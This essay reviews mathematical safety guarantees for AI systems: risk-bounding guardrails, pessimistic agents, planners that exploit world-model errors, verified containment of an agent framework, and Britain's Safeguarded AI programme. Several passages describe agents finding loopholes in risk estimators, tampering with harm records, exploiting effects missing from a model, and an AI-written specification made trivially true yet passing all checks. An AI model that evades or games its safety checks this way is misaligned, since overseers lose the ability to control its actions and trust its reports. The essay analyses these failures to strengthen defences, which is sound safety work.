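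One rule for estimating the probability of harm picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm, then uses that theory's prediction. After enough data, this estimate is provably never below the true probability of harm. By then, the true theory has the highest posterior. The theory the rule picks has at least as large a product as the true theory but no higher a posterior, so its predicted chance of harm must be at least as high.

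The theorem assumes that the true theory has a prior probability above zero and that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A system that takes actions violates the second assumption, because its actions affect what it observes next. The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough.

A second theorem does not require independent data. Its estimate comes from ranking the theories by posterior and keeping each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The estimate is the highest chance of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. For the cart, α = 0.05 keeps the dry-floor and oily-floor theories, so the estimate is 0.02. Lowering α to 0.005 also keeps the failing-brakes theory and raises the estimate to 0.5.

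Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is high enough at every moment and for every possible action. This holds because false theories are unlikely to gain much on the true one by chance. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ, and the rule keeps the true theory as long as its posterior stays above that level.

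This guarantee requires a lot of caution. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in 1,000 and people accept a 1% chance that the bound fails, α has to be below one in 100,000. At that level, many far-fetched theories remain under consideration.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. There are 1,024 theories about the rewards, all equally probable at the start, and one is true. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeds a limit. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each version.

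With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. Each theory had a prior of 1 in 1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee once α is above about 0.001. Anyone who chooses a larger α to earn more reward has to rely on experiments.

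When the limit was 10%, explosions were common even with a guardrail that used the true theory, because the limit applies to each step separately. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has about a 7% chance (0.9²⁵) of surviving.

### Pessimism about events nobody has described

The committee can be cautious about oil only if somebody has put oil into one of its theories. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to protect against events that the designers have never thought of. Their idealised agent works as follows:

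1. It starts with a prior over a huge set of world models and updates it with every observation.
2. It ranks the models by posterior and keeps the top ones until together they account for more than a fraction β of the total.
3. For each plan, it works out the expected reward in the worst of these models, and it chooses the plan whose worst case is best.
4. It hands the decision to a mentor, such as a human, if every plan has a worst case of zero. It may also do so if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

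Let E be an event that has not happened yet, and μ the true model of the world. The set of models also contains a twin of μ, which is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Observations before E fit both models equally well, so they can never rule out the twin. If the agent keeps the twin among its top models, any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor, even though nobody has described E to it.

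Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes E for the first time with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior of the twin. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. They also prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less.

They suggest that w is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because a long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could make the true model probable before the agent starts. But that period can't make the twin more probable relative to the true model, because both fit the data equally well. A common choice of prior halves a model's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If describing E takes 40 bits, the twin stays about a trillion times less probable than the true model, however much the agent learns. For a 99% guarantee, β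 would have to be within about 10⁻¹⁴ of 1.

An agent that cautious would also take seriously the theory that all reward ends if the cart turns left on a Tuesday. It would leave left turns on Tuesdays to the mentor until the mentor had made one.

The theorem also covers less than its title suggests. It applies to an event E only if a program can determine from the agent's past actions and observations whether the next action causes E. If the cart has no sensor for its load, its records are the same whether or not a loose box is on top, so "braking hard with a loose box" doesn't qualify. "Braking hard" alone would qualify, but the cart has already done that many times.

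Cohen and Hutter ran no experiments, and their agent would need far too much computation to run except with very simple models. Their proof is useful because it shows that caution about undescribed events is mathematically possible.

### Whether the truth has to be on the list

Both approaches assume that the true world is among the hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. The inheritance objection is directed at this bridging assumption about coverage. If none of the hypotheses includes boxes, even the highest estimate of danger doesn't account for them.

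Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories closest to it. But "closest" here means best at predicting the observations, and the theory that best predicts the cart's speeds may not include any boxes.

Cohen and Hutter call the assumption "innocuous" if the set of models is large enough, for instance if it contains every model that a computer program can represent. This is probably the best answer in principle to the objection that nobody can list omissions in advance. A rule generates the models, so people don't have to list them, and the set includes programs that describe warehouses with loose boxes.

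No computer can go through that whole list of hypotheses, though. A practical system would consider only a small selection, and at least one hypothesis in it would have to include the box. Otherwise, the search for models would have the same gap as the model. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an open problem, and would like bounds that need only partial explanations rather than one theory that is correct about the whole world.

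In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) described how a neural network might learn to estimate such posteriors. Their hypotheses are causal models of any length, expressible in ordinary language, mathematics or code. The researchers still require at least one of these models to be correct, and defend this by arguing that every known scientific model can be written this way.

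Their main theorem bounds the probability of a different danger, that training will produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. The bound is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training target equally well, and C is the factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. They argue that both are small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which the training doesn't reward.

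This guarantee holds relative to the posterior, not the real world. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data. For example, a perfectly honest predictor whose data included no loose loads would approve the cart's emergency stop.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that works without a list of hypotheses. The agent asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and applies the answer to similar ones. The paper proves that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor in the long run, while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreversible.

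They assume *local generalisation* instead of a true hypothesis, which means that lessons from one situation carry over to others in proportion to how similar they are. This assumption can also leave a gap. If a film of clear oil looks like a dry floor to the cart's camera, the agent will treat the situation as familiar and won't ask. The proved bound on the average shortfall per step can also shrink very slowly. If a situation has ten independent features, the agent must operate about four million times as long to halve the bound.

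*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) also removes the mentor. The agent does nothing unless it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic, which essentially limits it to acting in situations fairly similar to those it knows.

No method is likely to avoid such assumptions entirely. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two possible actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Caution doesn't help, because the agent cannot tell which action is the cautious one. The inheritance objection therefore applies to learned caution as well as to proofs, and the practical question is which assumptions people can check.

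### Plans that succeed through the model's errors

So far, we have assumed that errors in the model are unrelated to which plan the planner chooses. That is reasonable for a planner that chooses more or less at random, but a capable planner compares many plans and picks the one that looks best in the model. That plan may look best because the model overrates it rather than because it is good.

Suppose the cart's model overestimates the friction on a few freshly polished stretches of floor and underestimates it elsewhere. The cart can then drive too fast on the polished stretches and must drive more slowly than necessary on the rest of the floor. A planner that minimises travel time will send the cart over the polished stretches and avoid the rest, just as it exploits flawed proxies in a specification. The model's errors can therefore be dangerous even if they cancel out on average.

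A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Assume that each candidate plan has a probability ε of depending on an error in the model, independently of the others, and that such a plan always looks better than a sound one. A planner that compares k plans then picks a flawed one with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.0001, this gives:

| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan depends on an error |
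|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.99995 |

Searching among many plans lowers the safety level just as running for many steps does. If a planner compares 1,000 plans at each step, the level falls to 0.37 after ten steps, which would take 10,000 steps without the search. Real errors don't always make a plan look better, so the table is a worst case, but it shows why an average ε can be badly misleading.

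The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ is still correct if ε describes the plans the system carries out. But then ε depends on the planner as well as the model, so engineers who measure it with one planner can't assume the same value holds for a better one.

In practice, planners sometimes choose plans that score well only because the world model is wrong. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often this happens with two common planning methods that use *latent world models*, which are neural networks that predict the future in a compressed form instead of as complete images. These methods generate many sequences of actions, score each one with the model, and search further around the best. In one comparison, the rates ranged from 7% to 52%. Restricting the planners to less extreme actions removed only some of these plans, and the models could not be used to detect them. Other researchers have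 tried planning with several models at once, or penalising plans that enter regions where the model is uncertain.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if one policy is better than another according to the model but worse in the real environment. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from. It also derives a "safe horizon", a length of time within which a planner can avoid a weaker form of exploitation.

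A safety guarantee can hold even if its model ranks policies incorrectly, as long as every plan that is safe in the model is also safe in reality. Suppose the cart's model allows for oil everywhere. The planner may then choose a long detour over a shortcut that is actually dry and quicker. The model is exploitable because it ranks the two routes wrongly, but the cart still doesn't hit anything.

If a check uses a sound overapproximation, no dangerous plan can pass it, including any that a highly capable planner would find. The planner's search therefore doesn't need to be restricted.

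Soundness is therefore worth much more than accuracy when the system is capable, but it has to hold in every situation the system can bring about. Suppose the cart needs more distance to stop when it is coming down a loading ramp. An ordinary planner might never use the ramp, but a better planner might discover that it is a shortcut, and a model that was sound for the first planner's behaviour would then no longer be sound.

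If the chance that the model is unsound is 0.001, and an unsound model leads to harm with probability 0.1, the total risk is about 0.0001. A stronger planner finds the model's flaws more reliably, so the probability of harm from an unsound model rises towards 1 and the total risk towards 0.001. The total can't rise much further, because a sound model has no such flaws to exploit. For a very capable planner, then, a guarantee is about as good as the evidence that the model is sound, and that evidence can't be the model's average performance.

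The second theorem of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues has some of the same strength, since its bound covers every possible action at every moment. An agent can't defeat it by choosing unusual actions if the truth is among the theories and the calculations are exact. In practice, a neural network would estimate the bound, and the agent could search for actions on which the network is wrong. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

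They also consider an agent that tampers with the records of harm. As long as the recording works, the theory that harm has occurred and the theory that someone has recorded harm make the same predictions, so data can't distinguish them. If the agent once prevents a harm from being recorded, the evidence favours the wrong theory. They propose setting α very low to keep both theories under consideration. If tampering counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. This is a sensible use of pessimism, but it again depends on having a theory in which tampering is possible.

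### The capability ceiling

Proponents don't claim that the approach would work for an arbitrarily intelligent system. Ammann intends it for systems within a range of capabilities. Systems at the lower end are more dangerous than those that significantly help malicious people cause large-scale harm. They might be able to manipulate the people they talk to, copy themselves to other computers, or do research that improves AI. Systems at the upper end must still be unable to "discover and exploit new physical principles in silico", meaning by computation alone.

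The upper limit makes sense because people can defend a world model as sound on the grounds that it allows everything known physics allows. If an AI system knew of physical effects that its overseers didn't, it could choose actions whose consequences no existing model included. The overseers couldn't estimate the chance of this, since any estimate would be based on the physics they knew.

In practice, the ceiling may be lower. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. Neither those attacks nor Spectre required new physics. A system can defeat a guarantee by finding any effect missing from the model, and somebody already knows about most of the missing effects.

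It would therefore be safer to define the ceiling relative to a particular model than to physics as a whole. The ceiling would then depend on how thoroughly the system can search for the model's omissions, compared with how thoroughly people have already searched using whatever AI help they can trust. A simple cart in a fenced warehouse has few places to look, but a system with internet access and general engineering knowledge has many, and it could exceed the limits of its model long before it discovered new physics.

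## Limiting guarantees to domains that can be modelled

A capable system might defeat a guarantee by exploiting something the guarantee's world model omits. One response is to offer guarantees only for domains that can be modelled almost completely, such as a program, a lock or a power grid, and not for cities or human minds. Where even a small system is too complicated to model, engineers can rebuild it so that a proof becomes possible. This response gives up some of the original ambition, so critics question how much such guarantees would matter as well as whether they hold.

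### Designing systems to be verified

Omohundro argues that engineers can design their systems with verification in mind, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs. This is his answer to the common objection that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

Suppose a program has to find a pallet in a warehouse's stock list. If it keeps searching until it finds the pallet, proving that it stops requires proving that the pallet is on the list. If it checks each of the list's 5,000 entries once, it stops after at most 5,000 checks, whatever the list contains. Pérez-Acle's theorem still applies, so a sound gatekeeper will reject some safe programs, but programmers can mostly avoid writing the ones it would reject.

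Omohundro wants to treat physical objects the same way. *Provably Safe AI*, a list of projects that he and Ben Goldhaber drew up in 2024, includes a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. In an ordinary lock, the same parts sense the pattern on the key and check whether it is right, and lockpickers exploit this. Omohundro would separate the two functions, so that the part a stranger can touch carries no information about the correct key. The proof would then have to show that the design lets no information pass from one part to the other, and it wouldn't need a list of picking techniques.

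Such a proof still has bridging assumptions. Omohundro says that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. He notes that engineers have good models of how steel bends, but someone who tampers with a beam's manufacture can make those models wrong. He also mentions that certain access patterns can flip bits in neighbouring rows of some memory chips. The chip's digital model rules this out, so he thinks a full solution would probably have to model the chip's materials and electromagnetic behaviour. Designing for verification reduces the number of assumptions and lets people choose which ones remain, but somebody still has to check those.

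Tegmark's talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, applies the idea to AI. People would ask a powerful neural network to write an ordinary program that controls a machine, together with a proof that the program meets a specification, instead of putting the network itself in charge. Tegmark calls this *vericoding*. In his group's tests in 2025, AI succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language built for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in the proof assistant Lean. The group was also applying the method to the messaging app Signal.

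The neural network can be opaque, since only the program gets deployed. But this approach requires a program that can do the job and a specification of the job. A route planner for the cart probably meets both requirements, while a system that comforts the bereaved or negotiates with suppliers probably doesn't. When Omohundro said that an AI which can't supply a proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting", a commenter replied that such a rule would almost certainly be cripplingly uncompetitive if it covered every potentially dangerous use. Both may be right, in which case companies would have a strong incentive to ignore the rule.

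### Suitable and unsuitable domains

Ammann prefers well-understood domains without chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, to chatbots. She also considers the management of research and development suitable, and accepts modelling human behaviour where people's differences average out.

Averaging over many homes makes demand on an electricity grid easier to predict if the homes behave independently. Suppose a grid serves a million homes, and in any given minute each has a 1% chance of running a 3 kW kettle, independently of the others. The grid operator can't predict any one household, but the expected demand from kettles is 30 MW, and the chance that it exceeds 32 MW is less than one in a billion. Now suppose a tenth of the homes are watching the same football match and put the kettle on at half-time. Those homes alone draw 300 MW. The earlier estimate fails, despite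 correct arithmetic, because the homes are not using their kettles independently.

A model that assumed nothing about how households behave would avoid this error. If each home has one kettle, the total can't exceed 3,000 MW, whatever is on television. That limit may be too expensive to plan for, so the operator might assume that at most a fifth of the kettles are on at once, which gives 600 MW. The operator could check this assumption against years of records. But those records would become less useful if an AI started setting electricity prices, because a sudden price cut could make many households switch on appliances at the same time. So even in a suitable domain, how well the evidence supports the model may depend on what the AI controls.

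Software is even more suitable, since people wrote it and can read every line. Supply chains are less suitable because they involve strikes, storms and customs officials, although a company can measure stocks and delivery times. Simply dividing domains into closed and open is therefore a little misleading. A power grid's voltages can be modelled as a closed system, for example, but demand for its electricity also depends on outside events such as football matches.

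Ammann accepts that each application would be narrow. She expects generality to come from the workflow, which people could use to produce separate guarantees in many fields. That would spread the benefits, but modellers would have to establish new bridging assumptions each time, and no collection of narrow guarantees covers how the systems interact. For example, the cart and the sprinkler system may each be safe in its own model while the cart blocks the sprinkler's valve.

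### A verified boundary around an AI agent

A modeller can leave an AI's behaviour completely open if the AI can act only through a small piece of ordinary software. A small model can then cover an AI agent even though nobody can predict what a large language model will do. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a guarantee of this form for an *agentic framework*, the software that turns a language model's outputs into actions such as reading a file or running a tool.

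The example is PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework whose interface allows four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only within a designated folder, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. In the proof, the AI is a procedure with no defined contents that may return any action the interface allows. The result therefore holds whether the AI is helpful, malfunctioning or trying to break the rules, and it does not depend on how the AI was trained or what it wants.

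The proof uses two models. The abstract one describes how a framework that follows the policy behaves, and the concrete one describes how PocketFlow's main loop works. At each step, a model is in a state s, receives an action a from the AI, produces an event e and moves to a new state s′. The event might be reading a file, or nothing at all if the framework rejects the action. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that each step either satisfies or violates. The theorem has two premises:

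1. Every step of the abstract model satisfies its policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
2. The two models start in matching states. From matching states, every step of the concrete model has a counterpart in the abstract model, with the same action, a matching event and a matching new state. If the counterpart satisfies the abstract policy, the concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

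It follows that every step of the concrete model satisfies its policy, whatever the AI does. By the second premise, the first step of any concrete run has a counterpart in the abstract model. The resulting states match, so the next step has a counterpart too, and so on. These counterparts form a run of the abstract model with the same actions. By the first premise, every step of that run satisfies the abstract policy, so by the second premise, every step of the concrete run satisfies the concrete policy.

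For PocketFlow, the Dafny verifier checks both premises in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the program. Dafny then translates the verified code into Python, the language it runs in.

The theorem concerns two models. To apply it to a deployed agent, Moon and Varshney assume without proof that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the modelled interface and appears in the model as an event. They call this *effect exclusivity*. If it holds, every outside effect complies with the policy. The theorem doesn't cover the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware, and they recommend separate isolation for those. The warehouse cart's proof similarly assumed that the planner could not release the brakes.

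Moon and Varshney list three possible sources of failure. The proof that the two models match may fail, which the verifier would report. The model may omit an outside effect, or the policy may not capture what people intended. The last two are failures of the familiar bridging assumptions. The theorem means that nobody has to model the AI correctly, which is a big gain because the AI is the part people understand least, but the inheritance objection still applies to everything else that has to be modelled.

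Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable, since the remaining question is whether deterministic code matches its specification. They are right about the theorem. Whether effect exclusivity holds also depends on the software and hardware rather than on the AI. But if it doesn't hold, a more capable AI would probably do more harm, for the same reason that a flawed world model is more dangerous with a better planner.

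The policy can refer only to actions, their details, the resulting events and the state of the system. It can therefore forbid payments to unapproved accounts or the deletion of certain files, but it can't require truthfulness or rule out deception and manipulation, because these depend on what the agent's words mean. For example, if an agent is allowed to send the warehouse manager a daily report, a policy can fix who receives the report but can't require it to be true. Moon and Varshney acknowledge this limit and leave such properties to other methods.

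The guarantee's value also depends on how narrow the interface is. If the interface has four kinds of action and an approved list of tools, the policy rules out a lot. But if one of the permitted actions is to run any command on the computer, proving that the agent takes only permitted actions establishes very little. A narrower interface makes the guarantee stronger but limits what the agent can do. Moon and Varshney see larger frameworks, with dozens of kinds of action, as the real engineering test.

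Moon and Varshney also found a vacuous guarantee in their experiment. AI models wrote the formal specifications and proofs, and the step that wrote the safety property normally could not see the framework's code, so that it couldn't simply redescribe what the code already did. Automated checks then tested whether the proof would fail if somebody gutted it or introduced a plausible error. For comparison, Moon and Varshney let the AI see the code. With an agent that retrieves documents, the property's template had no field for the effects that mattered, and the AI left the nearest field empty. This made the safety requirement trivially true, but the specification still passed every check. They propose also checking that each requirement applies to something that can happen.

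### The course of Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, has changed its choice of domains. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set up the programme. Ammann restates its original aim, from early 2024, as showing that frontier AI could be economically useful in business-critical and safety-critical domains under mathematical safety guarantees. The programme concentrated on *cyber-physical systems*, such as power grids, in which software controls physical processes. It had three parts: tools for modelling and proof, AI systems trained to use them, and applications.

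ARIA cancelled the second part in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that general models would probably soon have many of the skills ARIA would have paid a specialised team to develop. Shortly before applications for the funding closed, he thought it more likely than not that he would select nobody, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

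Dalrymple wanted to use the tools for software, hardware and groups of AI agents that people can audit, as well as for controlling physical systems. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between two points on the internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to have dedicated wires for such connections, and moving the connections to the internet has exposed these systems to attack. He gave two reasons for the new direction. The first was that the programme needs results sooner if AI is going to change society sooner, and information technology gives faster feedback. The second was that people will need good ways to oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects on their own.

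He thought AI developers could benefit too, by using the open-source tools to train models. A proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests because the model has to prove that its code is right in every case. This helps only if the model can't earn the reward by weakening the theorem.

Ammann had become director by the time of the second programme thesis, in May 2026. The thesis makes cybersecurity the first application, arguing that the need is urgent and the potential for progress unusually strong. AI is getting better at attacking computers, and proof has historically taken too much effort to extend to large systems. Ammann cites as a precedent HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, such as the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. ARIA also focused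 on making society more resilient because the prospects for international agreement had worsened.

In its explanations, ARIA cites the speed of AI, the urgency of cyber defence and international politics, but doesn't mention the inheritance objection. In November 2025 the agency said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. Ammann still plans to move on to physical systems as the tools mature, covering energy, transport, telecommunications, supply chains and medical devices. Some of these systems would have a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so others would have to do much of this work.

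Whatever the motive for the new order, it starts with the domains where the bridging assumptions are easiest to support. The thesis also sets a lower goal for the most open domains, such as climate, epidemics and the economy. It aims to make scientific models in these domains more formal and easier to audit, without certifying a machine to act on them. It also suggests that verifiers in these domains may have to check consistency instead of correctness, and Smith proposed much the same change of vocabulary in 1985.

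### Feasible in one place, important in another

This flexibility about domains raises Hatfield-Dodds's complaint again: advocates argue that the method is feasible by pointing to closed domains, and that it is important by pointing to the dangers of powerful AI. He acknowledges that different people often make the two arguments, so each person may be consistent. But someone who accepts both may conclude that the method can control powerful general AI, which neither argument supports.

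Some advocates make very broad claims. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro describe provable safety as the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Ammann makes a much more limited claim, that guaranteed safe AI is one part of a portfolio and does not solve all the risks of AI.

On the question of importance, she argues that secure infrastructure is valuable in itself. If power grids, hospitals and banks ran on verified software, malicious people and AI systems that had escaped human control would find it harder to cause large-scale damage, and society would have more time to deal with other dangers. She also argues that proofs can help rivals cooperate, since each can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. Two countries might agree, for example, that no data centre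 will use more than a certain amount of computation to train an AI. By the second thesis, however, an outsider still needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system in question.

The 2025 blog post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* takes a similarly modest view. It argues for hardening infrastructure and quotes a researcher whose "survival plan routes through SSH a lot" (SSH is the standard software for logging in to remote computers). It also warns that a computer system will still have holes even if one of its modules has none.

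This reply largely answers the charge, because the feasibility and the importance now concern the same domain, but it also narrows the claim. Someone in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* said that verified voting systems and markets would do nothing about AI-designed biological weapons, and asked how such a programme could be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro replied that the modest projects are only a first stage, but that more advanced ones can't be built without them. He had signed a public letter calling for a pause, but expected any pause to be short and wanted people to use the time to prepare verified systems.

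The difficulty returns in the later stages of Omohundro's plan. Another critic pointed out that an AI could build its own equipment outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge" and said that the final states he had in mind require all AIs to operate within a single proven infrastructure. He expected the period before that to be the most dangerous. In the final states, the closed domain would have to include every powerful computer in the world, which would make it about as open as a domain can be. Verified infrastructure seems worth having well before then, but its success in banks and power stations would be weak evidence that the larger plan could work.

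Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and others, also doubts that a domain stays closed once people use it. He regards safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it. As an exercise, he invites readers to write a world model and a specification that would block unsafe outcomes in a biology laboratory without blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research.

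### The bet on a lock

Hatfield-Dodds called the unpickable lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or at the hands of lockpickers. The lock is a reasonable test because it is small, mechanics is well understood, and nobody has to model human psychology. Another participant in the discussion accepted the bet, putting up $1,000 against his $10,000, and would break even if the lock had about a 9% chance of success.

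Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, a proof that the design resists mechanical picking, and at least three consistent copies of the lock. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. If these conditions are met, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick the lock, for instance in an open challenge at the hacking conference Defcon. They can study the design beforehand, so that the lock can't rely on secrecy. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one of them succeeds and loses if credible attempts fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, both sides give half their stakes to charity.

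Even for a lock, problems with the specification arose immediately. One commenter asked whether using a custom-built device that does something mechanically surprising would count as picking, and suggested ruling out a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another replied that any definition will have holes nobody anticipated, and that finding a good definition is a large part of the work. They wanted a trusted third party to judge whether the definition in the eventual proof was adequate. The bettors chose an arbiter from the team that runs LessWrong, the forum where they made the bet.

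The participant who accepted the bet later put the chance of winning below 10%. No relevant project combining physical and digital systems had started in the previous six months. The participant didn't concede, however, because they were unsure how much AI could speed things up. In early December 2026, less than a month before the first deadline, there was no public sign of a verified lock.

Hatfield-Dodds will therefore probably win the bet, but most likely because nobody tried to build the lock. Omohundro had declined to bet on any of the projects, saying that he thought they should happen but wasn't predicting that they would. Without an attempt, we can't tell whether the proof was possible. The lack of one does suggest that proving theorems wasn't the main obstacle, because AI made proofs much easier to write over the same period. Somebody would still have had to write the lock's model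 and its definition of picking from scratch.
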